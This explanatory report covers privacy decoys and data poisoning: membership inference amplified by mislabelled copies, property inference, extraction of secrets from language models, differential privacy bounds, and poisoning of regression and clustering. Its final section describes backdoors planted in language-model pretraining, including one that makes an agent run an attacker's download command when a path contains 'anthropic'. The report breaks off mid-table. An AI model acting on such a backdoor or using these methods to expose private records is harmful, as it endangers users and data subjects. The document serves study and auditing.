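In a separate test with one person's searches, sending more decoys didn't help. The best classifier found 56% of the real searches whether TrackMeNot sent 30 decoys an hour or 10 a minute. But classifiers that Peddinti and Saxena trained on a different person's history recovered none of the real searches. TrackMeNot may therefore work better when the search engine can't link users to their earlier searches.

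Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) tried a method that needs no search history in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*. They grouped searches by meaning and assumed that the largest group was real, because people often make several related searches in a row while TrackMeNot mostly picks its searches at random. In logs of 79 and 131 searches, the largest group contained only real searches, but it included just 15% and 25% of all the real searches, respectively. In a log of 600, only about one in eight of the searches they picked out was real, because the decoys had formed groups of their own. The test covered only three people.

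AdNauseam may have done better. According to Input's *Use these privacy tools against Google's invasive ad profiling*, AdNauseam's creators ran tests in which Google failed to filter out most of the false clicks. This suggests that the clicks entered Google's data, but not that Google's profiles of AdNauseam users became less accurate.

### Random insertion and deletion

Unlike someone who uses TrackMeNot, a data holder can tell analysts exactly how it produced the false records. In *The Boundary Between Privacy and Utility in Data Anonymization*, Rastogi, Suciu and Hong propose a method that uses this advantage. The holder lists every possible record, meaning every combination of the values that appear in the table. It keeps each genuine record with probability p, adds each other possible record with probability q, and publishes p and q with the result.

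An analyst can then correct for the false records. If C records in the release have some property, out of Q possible records with that property, the estimate of the true count is

(C − qQ)/(p − q).

This is the same correction as in randomised response, and it works even when almost every record is false. Rastogi and colleagues tried the method on 30,162 records from US census data with nine attributes, which allow about 648 million combinations. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.00095, the release has about 15,000 genuine records and 616,000 false ones, which gives an η of 98%.

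Suppose 2,000 genuine records have a property that 1% of the possible records share. About 7,154 records in the release will have it, and the formula uses that number to estimate the true count of 2,000, with a random error of about 160. The error would be almost as large if the true count were 20, which would make the estimate useless. This imprecision is deliberate, because an accurate count of very few people could expose one of them.

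The privacy guarantee depends on how much the intruder already knows. If she starts with some probability that a particular record is genuine (her prior) and then sees it in the release, her new probability is

p × prior / (p × prior + q × (1 − prior)).

Rastogi and colleagues chose p and q to keep this below 20% for any intruder whose prior is at most about 0.05%, ten times that of an average possible record. This would not protect Doug, the lawyer with HIV, from an intruder who knows his other details and thinks there is a 20% chance that he has HIV, because her prior is far above that limit. If the hospital used the same p and q and his record appeared in the release, her estimate would rise to 99%. With the differentially private count at ε = 1, it could rise to only about 40%. The census settings correspond to an ε of about 6.3 for adding or removing one record.

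The hospital could increase q, but this would make the release larger, since it has about pn + qN rows, where n is the number of genuine records and N is the number of possible records. In the census example, lowering the 20% limit to 5% would increase the release from about 631,000 rows to 2.9 million and make the estimates less accurate.

Rastogi and colleagues also proved that no method can be both private and useful if the intruder's prior reaches the order of n/√N. For 30,000 records and a trillion possible ones, that is about 3%, ignoring constants. Related records also weaken the protection. Suppose an intruder believes that two brothers either both have diabetes or both don't, and she finds a matching record for each in the release. The chance that the holder invented both records is q², about one in a million, so she can be fairly sure they are genuine.

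### Decoys that trace an intruder

Decoys can also help a data holder find out who tried to re-identify people. In *AnonTokens* (Antonatos, Braghin and colleagues, 2019), a holder shares a k-anonymous table with a few dozen organisations. The holder adds a few real people from a public source, such as a voter list, who aren't in the original data. These people are easier to identify than anyone in the genuine table, and each organisation gets different ones. If someone later re-identifies one of them, the holder knows which organisation's copy they used.

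Antonatos and colleagues found plenty of suitable decoys. For a table with k = 5 drawn from one US state's list of 13 million voters, they had about 96,000 people to choose from when the holder could suppress up to 10% of the records. But an intruder may spot the decoys in three ways:

- Their equivalence class is an unusual size, such as 10 records in a table where most classes have about 50.
- They are suspiciously easy to identify. If the riskiest genuine class has a 3% chance of re-identification, a class with 7% stands out.
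- Two organisations compare their copies and look for classes that only one of them has.

The holder can deal with the first two by choosing less conspicuous decoys, though these are also less tempting. To counter the third, it can include some genuine classes in only one copy each, so that they look like decoys too. If each copy has two decoy classes and eight genuine classes that appear in no other copy, a class found in only one copy has a 20% chance of being a decoy.

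This protection removes data from each recipient's copy. With 20 organisations, each copy would lose the eight classes reserved for each of the other 19, or 152 classes. That is under 2% of the 9,027 classes in the k = 5 table, but the smallest table that Antonatos and colleagues considered for this defence had only 133 classes, fewer than the number to be removed. They also say that the approach doesn't suit public downloads, where the holder can't give each person a separate copy and keep track of it.

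Decoy records may also give honest researchers wrong results. If patients in a dementia study have an average age of 80, and 2% of the records are decoys with an average age of 50, the overall average falls by 0.6 years. Antonatos and colleagues suggest choosing decoys who resemble the patients, which would reduce this error but leave fewer people to choose from.

The people used as decoys are also at risk. If the table lists diagnoses, the holder has to invent one for each decoy, and an intruder could conclude that a voter who was never a patient has HIV. Antonatos and colleagues acknowledge that using real people as bait raises legal questions and questions about consent.

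### Random, realistic and targeted decoys

The number of decoys a person needs depends on how well the decoys fit the analysis. Suppose an insurer adds one point to a person's score for each search about diabetes, subtracts one for each search about running, and flags anyone with at least 10 points. If someone has made 30 searches about diabetes and none about running, random decoys that are equally likely to be about either topic would leave the score at 30 on average, however many there were.

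In every 100 decoys copied from other people's searches, one might be about diabetes and two about running. The person would need about 2,100 of these decoys to bring the score down to 9, but only 21 searches about running if they knew how the score worked. This protection would end if the insurer stopped counting searches about running.

Realistic decoys should be harder to filter out than random ones, especially if they resemble the user's own past searches. But that resemblance also reveals the user's interests, so the easier version of TrackMeNot's goal allows the search engine to learn them. Careless decoys can also harm the user. Peddinti and Saxena mention the concern that TrackMeNot could send searches about bombs or drug use, which would then appear in the user's history.

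Random decoys harm honest researchers the least, provided that the data holder publishes how it made them. Researchers lose some accuracy but can calculate how much. Realistic decoys cause errors that are hard to notice, and targeted ones can do the most damage per record because someone chose them to change a result. For example, decoys meant to mislead an insurer about diabetes would also mislead a researcher studying the disease. A holder who releases data with unlabelled decoys could offer to rerun a researcher's final analysis without them.

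### Poisoning AI training data in protest

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) describes a growing online movement to feed false or corrupted material to future AI models. Like AdNauseam's users, the participants want to make a company's data less valuable. But this does little for their privacy, because any true information about them stays in the training data.

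Results for older tools suggest that filtering could sometimes defeat this kind of campaign. Peddinti and Saxena's classifiers recognised nearly all of TrackMeNot's decoys after training on a week of its output. If a campaign publishes its poisoned material or a tool for making it, AI companies can collect examples and train a filter in the same way. Material that many volunteers write independently would probably be harder to recognise. Google also reportedly missed most of AdNauseam's clicks. Neither result comes from a test on AI training data, where the filters and the material are different.

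TechRadar warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Any poisoned data that gets past the filters could affect everyone who relies on the resulting model, including people who share the protesters' objections. It could also end up in public collections of web text, and a university group that trains a small model on one of these collections probably can't filter it as thoroughly as OpenAI or Google can.

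## Testing whether poisoned data make a model or synthetic dataset leak

Protesters who plant false material in AI training data leave their true information there too, and a model trained on that data can reveal some of it. The standard way to measure this is membership inference, which tests whether a given person's record was in the data. The answer alone can be harmful, as when a clinic trains a model on the records of its HIV patients and anyone who learns that Doug's record was in the training data also learns that he has HIV.

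Membership inference works because models usually do better on records they trained on. Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients will return within a month, and Doug did return. The model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the correct answer, might be 97% if it trained on Doug's record and 90% if it didn't. An intruder can estimate these two figures by training her own "shadow models" on similar data, half of them with Doug's record and half without.

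The true-positive rate of such a test is the share of people in the training data whom it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it flags. For example, if an intruder tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the clinic's data, a true-positive rate of 50% means that the test flags 50 of those 100. The false-positive rate determines how many of the other 9,900 it flags.

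| False-positive rate | Patients flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 50 | 2,376 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 5 | 91% |

Researchers often report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 1%, because a test that identifies a few people with near certainty reveals a serious leak, even if it does no better than guessing for everyone else.

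### How mislabelled copies expose a genuine record

An attacker who wants to know whether Doug's record is in the data would do much better to plant copies of it with the wrong answer than to plant exact copies. Exact copies would backfire, because the model would then do well on his record whether or not the genuine one was there.

The effect is easiest to see in a simple classifier that takes a majority vote of the three most similar past patients. The attacker plants two copies of Doug's record, one marked "returned" and one marked "stayed home", and a near-copy with a slightly different age, also marked "stayed home".

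| | Three most similar records | Prediction for Doug |
|---|---|---|
| Doug's record is in the data | Doug (returned), copy (returned), copy (stayed home) | Returned |
| Doug's record is not in the data | Copy (returned), copy (stayed home), near-copy (stayed home) | Stayed home |

Doug's record decides the vote, so a single prediction shows whether it is in the training data. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Truth Serum* that this always works on classifiers of this type, as long as no other record is as close to the target.

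Neural networks are less predictable, but the same principle applies. Training a network on several copies of a record with the same wrong label pushes it to predict that label. The genuine record then becomes an outlier that the network labels correctly only if it trained on it. In one of their examples, a picture of a ship, the network's confidence in the correct label was at least 99.98% with or without the picture in the training data. After they added 16 mislabelled copies, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% with the genuine picture and at most 2.4% without it. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the genuine picture was in the training data.

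### Eight planted copies among 25,000 pictures

Tramèr and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes, and trained each network on about 25,000 of them. They chose 250 pictures at random as targets and planted up to 16 mislabelled copies of each. With eight copies per target, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to 59%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rate rose from 22% to 69%.

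Eight copies among 25,000 pictures is an η of about 0.03%. Tramèr and colleagues measured the two false-positive rates in the clinic example on CIFAR-10, the first without planted copies and the second with them. The attack suits someone who wants to test only a few people, because the attacker has to plant separate copies for each one. Testing 10,000 people would take 80,000 copies.

An unremarkable record does not protect against the attack. For the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify, planting four copies of each raised the true-positive rate from 0.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 43%. The rate for the easiest 5% was already 73%, and planting copies made little difference. Planting copies also reduced the computation the attack needed, because with 16 copies per target a single confidence threshold for all pictures worked nearly as well as 128 shadow models.

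Accuracy fell from 92% to 88% with all 250 attacks running at once and up to 4,000 mislabelled copies in the data. An attack on one person would probably reduce accuracy too little to notice.

A similar attack can reveal a missing detail about someone. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on census records of 48,842 people to predict income, then tried to infer a person's gender from the network. Without planted records, their attack did worse than a guess based on the person's other details, so the network revealed nothing beyond ordinary correlations. Four or more planted copies beat that guess, and 16 raised the true-positive rate from 1% to 30% at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

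Newer tabular models make predictions from a small table that the user supplies with the question, so they don't need training on the data. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) tested these models on five datasets of 748 to 5,404 records. Planted copies raised the average true-positive rate from 9.9% to 75.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The threat also applies to organisations that pool encrypted data. Two hospitals can train a joint model without seeing each other's records, but if one gives all its own records the same label, the other's records become easier to identify. In a test with images, where the attacker supplied half the data, the true-positive rate across all of the other party's records rose from 9% to 16% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the finished model.

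### Exposing a whole class or the make-up of a dataset

An attacker can target a whole class of people, such as everyone with a certain diagnosis, instead of one particular person. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* by planting examples from the class with random wrong labels. General features don't distinguish these examples from the genuine ones, so the model has to memorise individual details.

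They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen outsider. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. With 1,000 planted pictures added to 10,000 genuine ones (an η of 9%), the AUC for aeroplanes rose from 0.69 to 0.93. AUC is an average, so it doesn't show how many people an intruder could identify with confidence.

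Someone who checks the labels might catch these pictures, so Chen and colleagues also developed a version with correct labels. It makes small changes to pictures of other things so that they resemble aeroplanes to the model but not to a person. Making these changes requires knowing which ready-made image-processing network the model is built on. They report that both versions had little effect on overall accuracy.

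Other attacks reveal facts about the dataset as a whole. For example, an attacker may want to know whether women in sales make up 1% or 3.5% of the 10,000 people in a company's data. Suppose the company trains a model to predict who has a high income, and none of these women do. The attacker adds 40 fake records of women in sales with high incomes. If there are 100 genuine records of women in sales, 29% of the total will show high incomes, but if there are 350, only 10% will. The model's confidence that a woman in sales has a high income will therefore be higher in the first case.

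Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar (2021) introduced this type of attack in *Property Inference from Poisoning*. With an η of 9–10%, they could identify the correct one of two shares over 90% of the time, using only the model's predictions and not its confidence. The property didn't have to be a column in the data. From a spam filter trained on the emails of the energy company Enron, they could infer how many of the emails had a negative tone, which could be valuable to a competitor that had helped train the filter.

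The attack in *SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) needed far fewer planted records because it used the model's confidence. With an η of 0.4%, it distinguished with 96% accuracy whether women in sales made up 1% or 3.5% of the data. It could also estimate a share without being given two values to choose between. For construction workers, who made up 3.0% of one dataset, the estimate was 32.6% without planted records and 3.1% with an η of 1%. Eight planted records were enough to tell, with at least 95% accuracy, whether a small group was present in the data.

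Chase and colleagues point out that differential privacy doesn't stop an attacker from learning such shares. It limits the effect of one person's record, but the attacker measures the combined effect of hundreds. It could still hide whether one or two people are in the data, since at ε = 0.1 two records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.22.

### Getting text out of language models

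Tramèr and colleagues also tried to recover a six-digit number from the training data of a small language model. Planted text reduced the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230 when they could also choose the words before the number. Otherwise, it reduced the number of guesses by a factor of about 3.5.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success. The attacker knows what kind of record contains the secret, such as a form with a social security number, but not the number itself. The planted examples make the model treat similar numbers as unlikely, so the number from the genuine record stands out.

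The test covered 100 secrets in each of nine models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. A secret counted as extracted if the model's probability of producing it was above a threshold, set at either 10% or 50%. An attacker has a 65% chance of seeing the secret in ten attempts if that probability is 10%, and a 75% chance in two attempts if it is 50%.

| Attacker's access | Secrets with a probability above 10% | Secrets with a probability above 50% |
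|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0–15% | 0–1% |
| Can only plant examples | 92–100% | 54–100% |
| Can also change the training procedure | 100% | 99–100% |

The models' scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. But each model was trained on its data 20 times over, which makes memorisation more likely, and the attacker had to know the text around each secret. An attacker who wants the social security number of a person whose records she has never seen may not know that text.

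An attacker who knows only the subject of the data can still extract some of it. Companies often adapt a language model to a task by training it further on users' conversations. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) planted training examples that encourage a model to produce questions on a given topic, then asked it for questions on many topics. Some of the questions it produced were ones that other users had contributed.

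In the strongest result, 50 planted examples among about 5,000 genuine ones raised the share of questions that came out almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%. In the weakest cases, even 100 planted examples made almost no difference. The effect was usually smaller when the attacker could only chat with the company's model rather than submit finished examples.

The leaked questions were about maths and coding, so the results don't show how often personal details would leak. Furukawa and Oprea found that filters for unusual text missed most of the planted examples. Training the model only on the answers, not on users' questions, reduced the leakage, but planted examples still increased it in most settings.

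### What private training guarantees

Differential privacy is the main defence against leaks about one person. The usual way to train a neural network with it is to limit how much each example can change the network at each step, then add noise. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *TAPAS*, explain how ε limits membership inference. For any attack,

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ,

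and a matching inequality applies to the people the test doesn't flag. Ignoring δ, which should be tiny, these are the highest true-positive rates that an attacker could reach at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% |

Planting more records doesn't raise these limits. At ε = 1, mislabelled copies can't come close to the 59% that Tramèr and colleagues reached, though the guarantee would allow it at ε = 10.

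Strong guarantees can greatly reduce accuracy, especially with small datasets. Wahdany and colleagues developed a private method for tabular models and measured its accuracy on the same five datasets, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 56% at ε = 1 and 71% at ε = 10, compared with 77% without privacy. Ordinary private training of a neural network scored only 52% at either setting. In the main tests, which didn't include planted copies, membership inference did little better than chance against the new method at both settings. Protection against planted copies therefore rests on the guarantee, which is very weak at ε = 10.

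Tramèr and colleagues argue that differential privacy would stop their attack, but they didn't test it. They instead tried a less demanding defence that limits the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, for each training example. A moderate limit removed most of the benefit of planting copies but did little against ordinary membership inference, which uses no planted copies. A much stricter limit reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but planting copies could still triple the attack's success, and the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%.

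Al Mamun and colleagues say they can get past differential privacy. They found that private training stopped the model from producing the secret. They then tried another method, which queries the model's loss on many candidate numbers and looks for one with a much lower loss than similar numbers.

| ε | Loss on new text | Position of the true secret among the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | Top 100 |
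| 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | First |
| Infinite | 0.71 | First |

The secret came first only when ε was infinite, which means that there was some noise but no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it scored below the average candidate, so a place in the top 100 may mean only that there weren't many more than 100 candidates. The experiment therefore doesn't show an attack getting past a meaningful guarantee. It couldn't have done so at a small ε, because the guarantee covers anything that someone calculates from the model, including its loss on candidate numbers. (This assumes that the secret appears in only one record.)

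Al Mamun and colleagues also report the test for only one secret in one small model, GPT-2 Small. Their attacker could change the training procedure and ask for the loss on any text, whereas many commercial services return only the generated text.

The results show that adding a little noise isn't enough, and why a company might be tempted to add no more. At a loss of 0.71, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely next words (or parts of words). At a loss of 4.81, the number of choices rises to about 120, which would make the model useless for most purposes. The loss was almost the same without poisoning, so the noise caused the increase. A company that says it used private training should publish ε and δ, and say whether they apply to one record or to everything one person contributed.

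### Planted records that mislead the test

The attacks above make membership tests more accurate, but planted records can also make them wrong. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) considers tests for whether a language model trained on a particular text or something very similar, such as a paraphrase. An attacker can replace unrelated training texts with others that still count as unrelated but raise the test's score for the target text, so the test flags a text that was never in the data. The attacker can also replace a similar text with one that still counts as similar but leaves the score low, so the test misses the target.

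A single replacement could make a test miss a text. In experiments with models trained further on a chosen dataset, several existing tests did much worse than random guessing. Mangaokar and colleagues also proved that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its resistance to this kind of poisoning. They suggest that a novelist could use a false positive to support a baseless copyright claim, or that somebody could make a company seem to have lied about including data from a minority group.

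This is a serious problem for an outside auditor who has only the finished model. A low score for Doug might mean that his record wasn't in the data, or that someone planted records to hide it. A data holder is in a better position because it knows whose records it used. It can train models with and without Doug's record and measure how often an attack tells them apart. Planted records might still defeat one attack and leave another working, so the holder should try several.

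### Auditing a release with planted records

A data holder can run the following audit before releasing a model or a synthetic dataset:

1. Choose some target records, including ordinary ones. Without planted records, unusual people are usually the easiest to identify, but mislabelled copies can expose anyone.
2. Decide how many records an attacker could plant, using the estimate of η for this dataset, and create them. For a classifier, mislabelled copies of the targets are a good start.
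3. Train many versions of the model, half with each target and half without, and include the same planted records in all of them. For a synthetic dataset, generate a table from each version.
4. Try several membership attacks on some of the versions, then measure the best one on the rest.
5. Repeat the audit without the planted records to see how much difference they make.

TAPAS, a free toolbox for auditing synthetic data, automates much of this. The holder can specify what the attacker knows and wants to learn, but not which records the attacker has planted, so the holder has to add those separately. Houssiau and colleagues convert the results into an effective ε by rearranging the inequality for the true-positive rate. If δ is negligible, a true-positive rate of 7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives an effective ε of ln(0.07/0.001), or 4.2. The 59% that Tramèr and colleagues reached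 by planting copies gives 6.4. An audit without planted records would therefore have made the same training method look considerably safer. If the effective ε is clearly higher than the ε that the holder claims, the software probably has a mistake.

Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many trials. If 1,000 versions without Doug's record produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. With a true-positive rate of 59%, this result supports an effective ε of at most about 5.3. Tramèr and colleagues pooled 250 targets across 128 models, which gave them about 16,000 trials with the target and 16,000 without.

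A successful attack proves a leak, but a release that withstands every attack tried may still be vulnerable to a better one. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward and Wang (2025) found that no single attack was best for every generator and dataset, and that combining several was more reliable.

### Synthetic tables made from poisoned data

A synthetic table contains records invented by a model that has learned the patterns in real ones, but publishing it can still leak information about the real records. *MIA-EPT* (2025) presents a membership attack that needs only the synthetic table, and reports measurable leaks from leading generators.

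Many companies test their synthetic tables by checking that the records aren't too close to the real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) report in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that half of the leading vendors rely on such checks alone. The checks usually compare an average or a low percentile of the distances, which provides little information about any one patient. Ganev and De Cristofaro also recommend testing the generator itself, since many customers can now use it to produce as many tables as they like.

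Published tests of whether planted records make generators of synthetic tables leak are hard to find, though some may exist. Results for classifiers may not carry over, because a generator learns how all the columns relate to each other instead of predicting one label.

There is still reason to expect a risk. Suppose a generator reproduces the exact share of each disease among male lawyers aged 38, and an attacker plants four records of such lawyers without HIV. If Doug is the only real lawyer in the group, the synthetic table will include such lawyers with HIV only if he has it. Most generators smooth over groups this small, which could hide his diagnosis. Planting more records might make the generator reproduce the group more faithfully, but it would also make Doug a smaller part of the group. The data holder would have to test its own generator to see which effect is stronger.

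Differential privacy with a small ε avoids this uncertainty. Once the holder has trained a generator this way, customers can produce any number of tables from it without weakening the guarantee.

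## Measuring how planted records change mined results

An attacker who doesn't care about Doug's diagnosis may still want to change what analysts conclude from the hospital's data. A data holder can measure this damage by running an analysis on clean data, repeating it with planted records added, and comparing the results. What to compare depends on the task.

### Association rules

Shops look for association rules, such as "customers who buy A also buy B". Suppose a shop has 10,000 baskets, 200 contain item A, and 60 of those also contain B. The rule "A implies B" then has a confidence of 30%, which is the share of baskets with A that also contain B. If an attacker plants 100 baskets that contain both items (an η of about 1%), 160 of the 300 baskets with A also contain B, and the confidence rises to 53%.

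In general, if A is in a baskets and c of those also contain B, planting m baskets with both items raises the confidence to (c + m)/(a + m). To reach a confidence of t, the attacker must plant (ta − c)/(1 − t) baskets, so 80 planted baskets would have been enough for 50%. Rules about rare items are the easiest to change. If A were in 5,000 baskets and B in 1,500 of those, the same 100 planted baskets would raise the confidence only from 30% to 31%.

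High confidence may just mean that B is popular, so analysts also calculate the lift, which is the confidence divided by the share of all baskets that contain B. If 3,000 of the genuine baskets contain B, the lift is 1, which means that buying A has no connection with buying B. The planted baskets raise the lift to 1.7, creating a false association.

An analyst can also work backwards from the mined result to a range for the true confidence. If 160 of 300 baskets with A contain B, and up to 100 of the 300 could be planted, the true confidence is between 30% (if 100 are planted and all contain both items) and 80% (if 100 are planted and all contain A without B). This range assumes that each planted basket counts once, which is not the case in the noisy protocols that Tong and colleagues attacked.

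Website features such as "people who viewed this also viewed" rely on counts of how often items are viewed together. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) describes how an attacker can steer these recommendations with fake visits to pairs of items. If a data holder adds fake baskets for privacy, analysts can correct for them, as they can with random insertion. In the scheme examined in *Privacy Preserving Association Rule Mining Revisited* (2008), analysts make this correction using the ratio of fake to real baskets and the average length of the fake ones.

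### Choosing the most damaging record

It is easy to see which baskets would strengthen a rule. With a more complicated model, the attacker has to work out how the analyst's fit will respond to each possible planted record. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as one optimisation inside another. Let T be the genuine training records, P the planted ones, and θ the numbers that define the model. The analyst chooses θ to fit all the records as closely as possible:

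θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L(T ∪ P, θ),

where the loss L measures how badly the model fits. The attacker chooses P to make the resulting model as bad as possible on a separate set of genuine records, V:

choose P to maximise W(V, θ*(P)),

where W is the attacker's measure of error. She has to solve the analyst's problem again for every P she considers.

For example, suppose an analyst predicts the dose of a drug as θ times a blood test score. Three genuine patients have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and need doses of 1, 2 and 3, so θ is 1. The attacker can add one fake patient, with a score and a dose each between 0 and 3. For simplicity, the attacker measures the error on the same three genuine patients.

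| Planted patient | Fitted θ | Mean squared error for genuine patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Score 1, dose 0 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Score 1, dose 3 | 1.13 | 0.08 |
| Score 3, dose 0 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Score 3, dose 3 | 1 | 0 |

The best choice is a score of 3 and a dose of 0, which cuts every predicted dose by 39%.

Trying every possible record takes too long when there are many attributes. The attacker can instead start with a mislabelled copy of a genuine record, change its values slightly in the direction that increases the error fastest, refit the model and repeat.

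### Early attacks on classifiers and regression

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this method on support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap. They trained one on 100 pictures to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. In their example runs, one planted picture (an η of 1%) raised the error rate on new pictures from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling a random picture raised it much less.

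The attacker in this experiment knew all the training data, and one picture matters more among 100 than it would among 100,000. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a well-chosen record can do far more harm than a random mistake. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later presented three attacks whose planted records also get past common filters for suspicious data.

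Jagielski and colleagues extended the method to linear regression, where the attacker can choose any value for the outcome as well as the inputs. They used 1,400 records from each of three datasets, on house prices, loans and doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with an η between 4% and 20%. In the worst case, planted records made the mean squared error 156 times higher, so a typical error was about 12 times larger. The attacks did less damage to the loan model, which fitted poorly even without planted records.

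Mean squared error is of little use to a doctor, so the paper also reports how much the predicted warfarin doses changed. The table gives the results at an η of 20% for ridge and LASSO, two common types of regression that penalise large coefficients.

| Share of patients | Predicted dose changed by at least (ridge) | Predicted dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
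| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

A hospital that checks identities is unlikely to have an η of 20%, but at 8% the predicted dose still changed by 75% or more for half of the patients. The attacker doesn't need the hospital's own data either, since attacks that Jagielski and colleagues designed on similar data usually worked about as well. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) presented another attack of this kind and tested it on a medical application.

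### Merging and splitting clusters

Clustering sorts records into groups without using labels, so an analyst has no correct answers to calculate an error rate against. The analyst can instead cluster the data with and without the planted records, then count the pairs of genuine records that share a cluster in one result but not the other.

Suppose six patients are aged 20, 22, 31, 47, 49 and 51. If single-linkage clustering joins groups whose nearest members are at most ten years apart, it produces two clusters, because 31 and 47 are 16 years apart. If an attacker adds a patient aged 39, who is eight years from each of those two, everyone ends up in one cluster. Of the 15 pairs of genuine patients, nine that were in different clusters are now in the same one.

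The analyst could lower the limit to seven years to separate the clusters again. But this also cuts off the 31-year-old, who is nine years older than the next patient, so two pairs still change.

Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, planted records between clusters in this way. They started with 990 pictures of the digits 0, 1 and 6, in three clusters. About two planted pictures (an η of 0.2%) split these into 100 clusters, the most the experiment allowed. In a test with 475 malware samples, 25 planted samples raised the number of clusters from about nine to between 20 and 25. Records planted in random positions had no effect on the genuine clusters in either test, because each formed a cluster of its own.

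The attacker knew all the data, which favours the attack. But Biggio and colleagues always chose the number of clusters that kept the result closest to the original. A real analyst wouldn't know the original and would probably do worse.

Single linkage is unusually easy to attack because one record can form a bridge between clusters, but later work covers other methods. *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes an attack on two popular alternatives, k-means and Ward's method. The attacker alters one existing record near the boundary between two clusters, without making it an outlier, and this causes unaltered records to be placed in the wrong cluster. The attack in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) also alters existing records and doesn't depend on a particular clustering method.

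### Harming one group without lowering overall accuracy

Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 90% of 10,000 patients, and an attack lowers its accuracy from 90% to 30% for a group of 100 of them. The overall accuracy is still 89.4%.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how an attacker can make a model less accurate for one group of people without seeing the training data. The attacker finds records of people similar to that group in another dataset, gives them the wrong label and adds them to the training data. In a model that predicts income from census records, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker planted two records for each genuine one in the group.

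They also tried the attack on CIFAR-10, after using a neural network to sort the pictures into 100 groups by similarity. For the five worst-affected groups, about 180 planted pictures among 25,000 (an η of 0.7%) lowered accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Accuracy on the other pictures fell by only 1.3 points. These were the five worst results out of 100, so an attacker who wants to harm one particular group may do less well. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that groups in the census data vary widely in vulnerability, even to stronger attacks.

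The remedy is to measure accuracy separately for each group, using records from a trusted source. This works only if each group is large enough. With 100 test patients in a group and a true accuracy of 90%, the random error is about three points, so a fall of 60 points would be obvious but a fall of three could easily be chance.

### Backdoors in language models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. Measuring it requires knowing how often the behaviour appears with the trigger and how often it appears without it.

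Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and a string of random words, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

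Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether planted text could teach a model a more dangerous behaviour and whether that behaviour would survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, 0.1% of it planted, then used clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. The planted documents looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software update, and stated that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for a certain command, which downloads a program from the attacker's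 server and runs it.

The largest model had a success rate of 92.7% after all the clean training, almost the same as the 92.0% after its first stage. To get this figure, Hu and colleagues wrote 995 requests that contained such a path and let the model respond to each one 32 times. A request counted as a success if at least one of the 32 responses contained the attacker's command. The success rate for a single response was much lower:

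| Parameters | At least one success in 32 responses | Single response |
|---|---|---|
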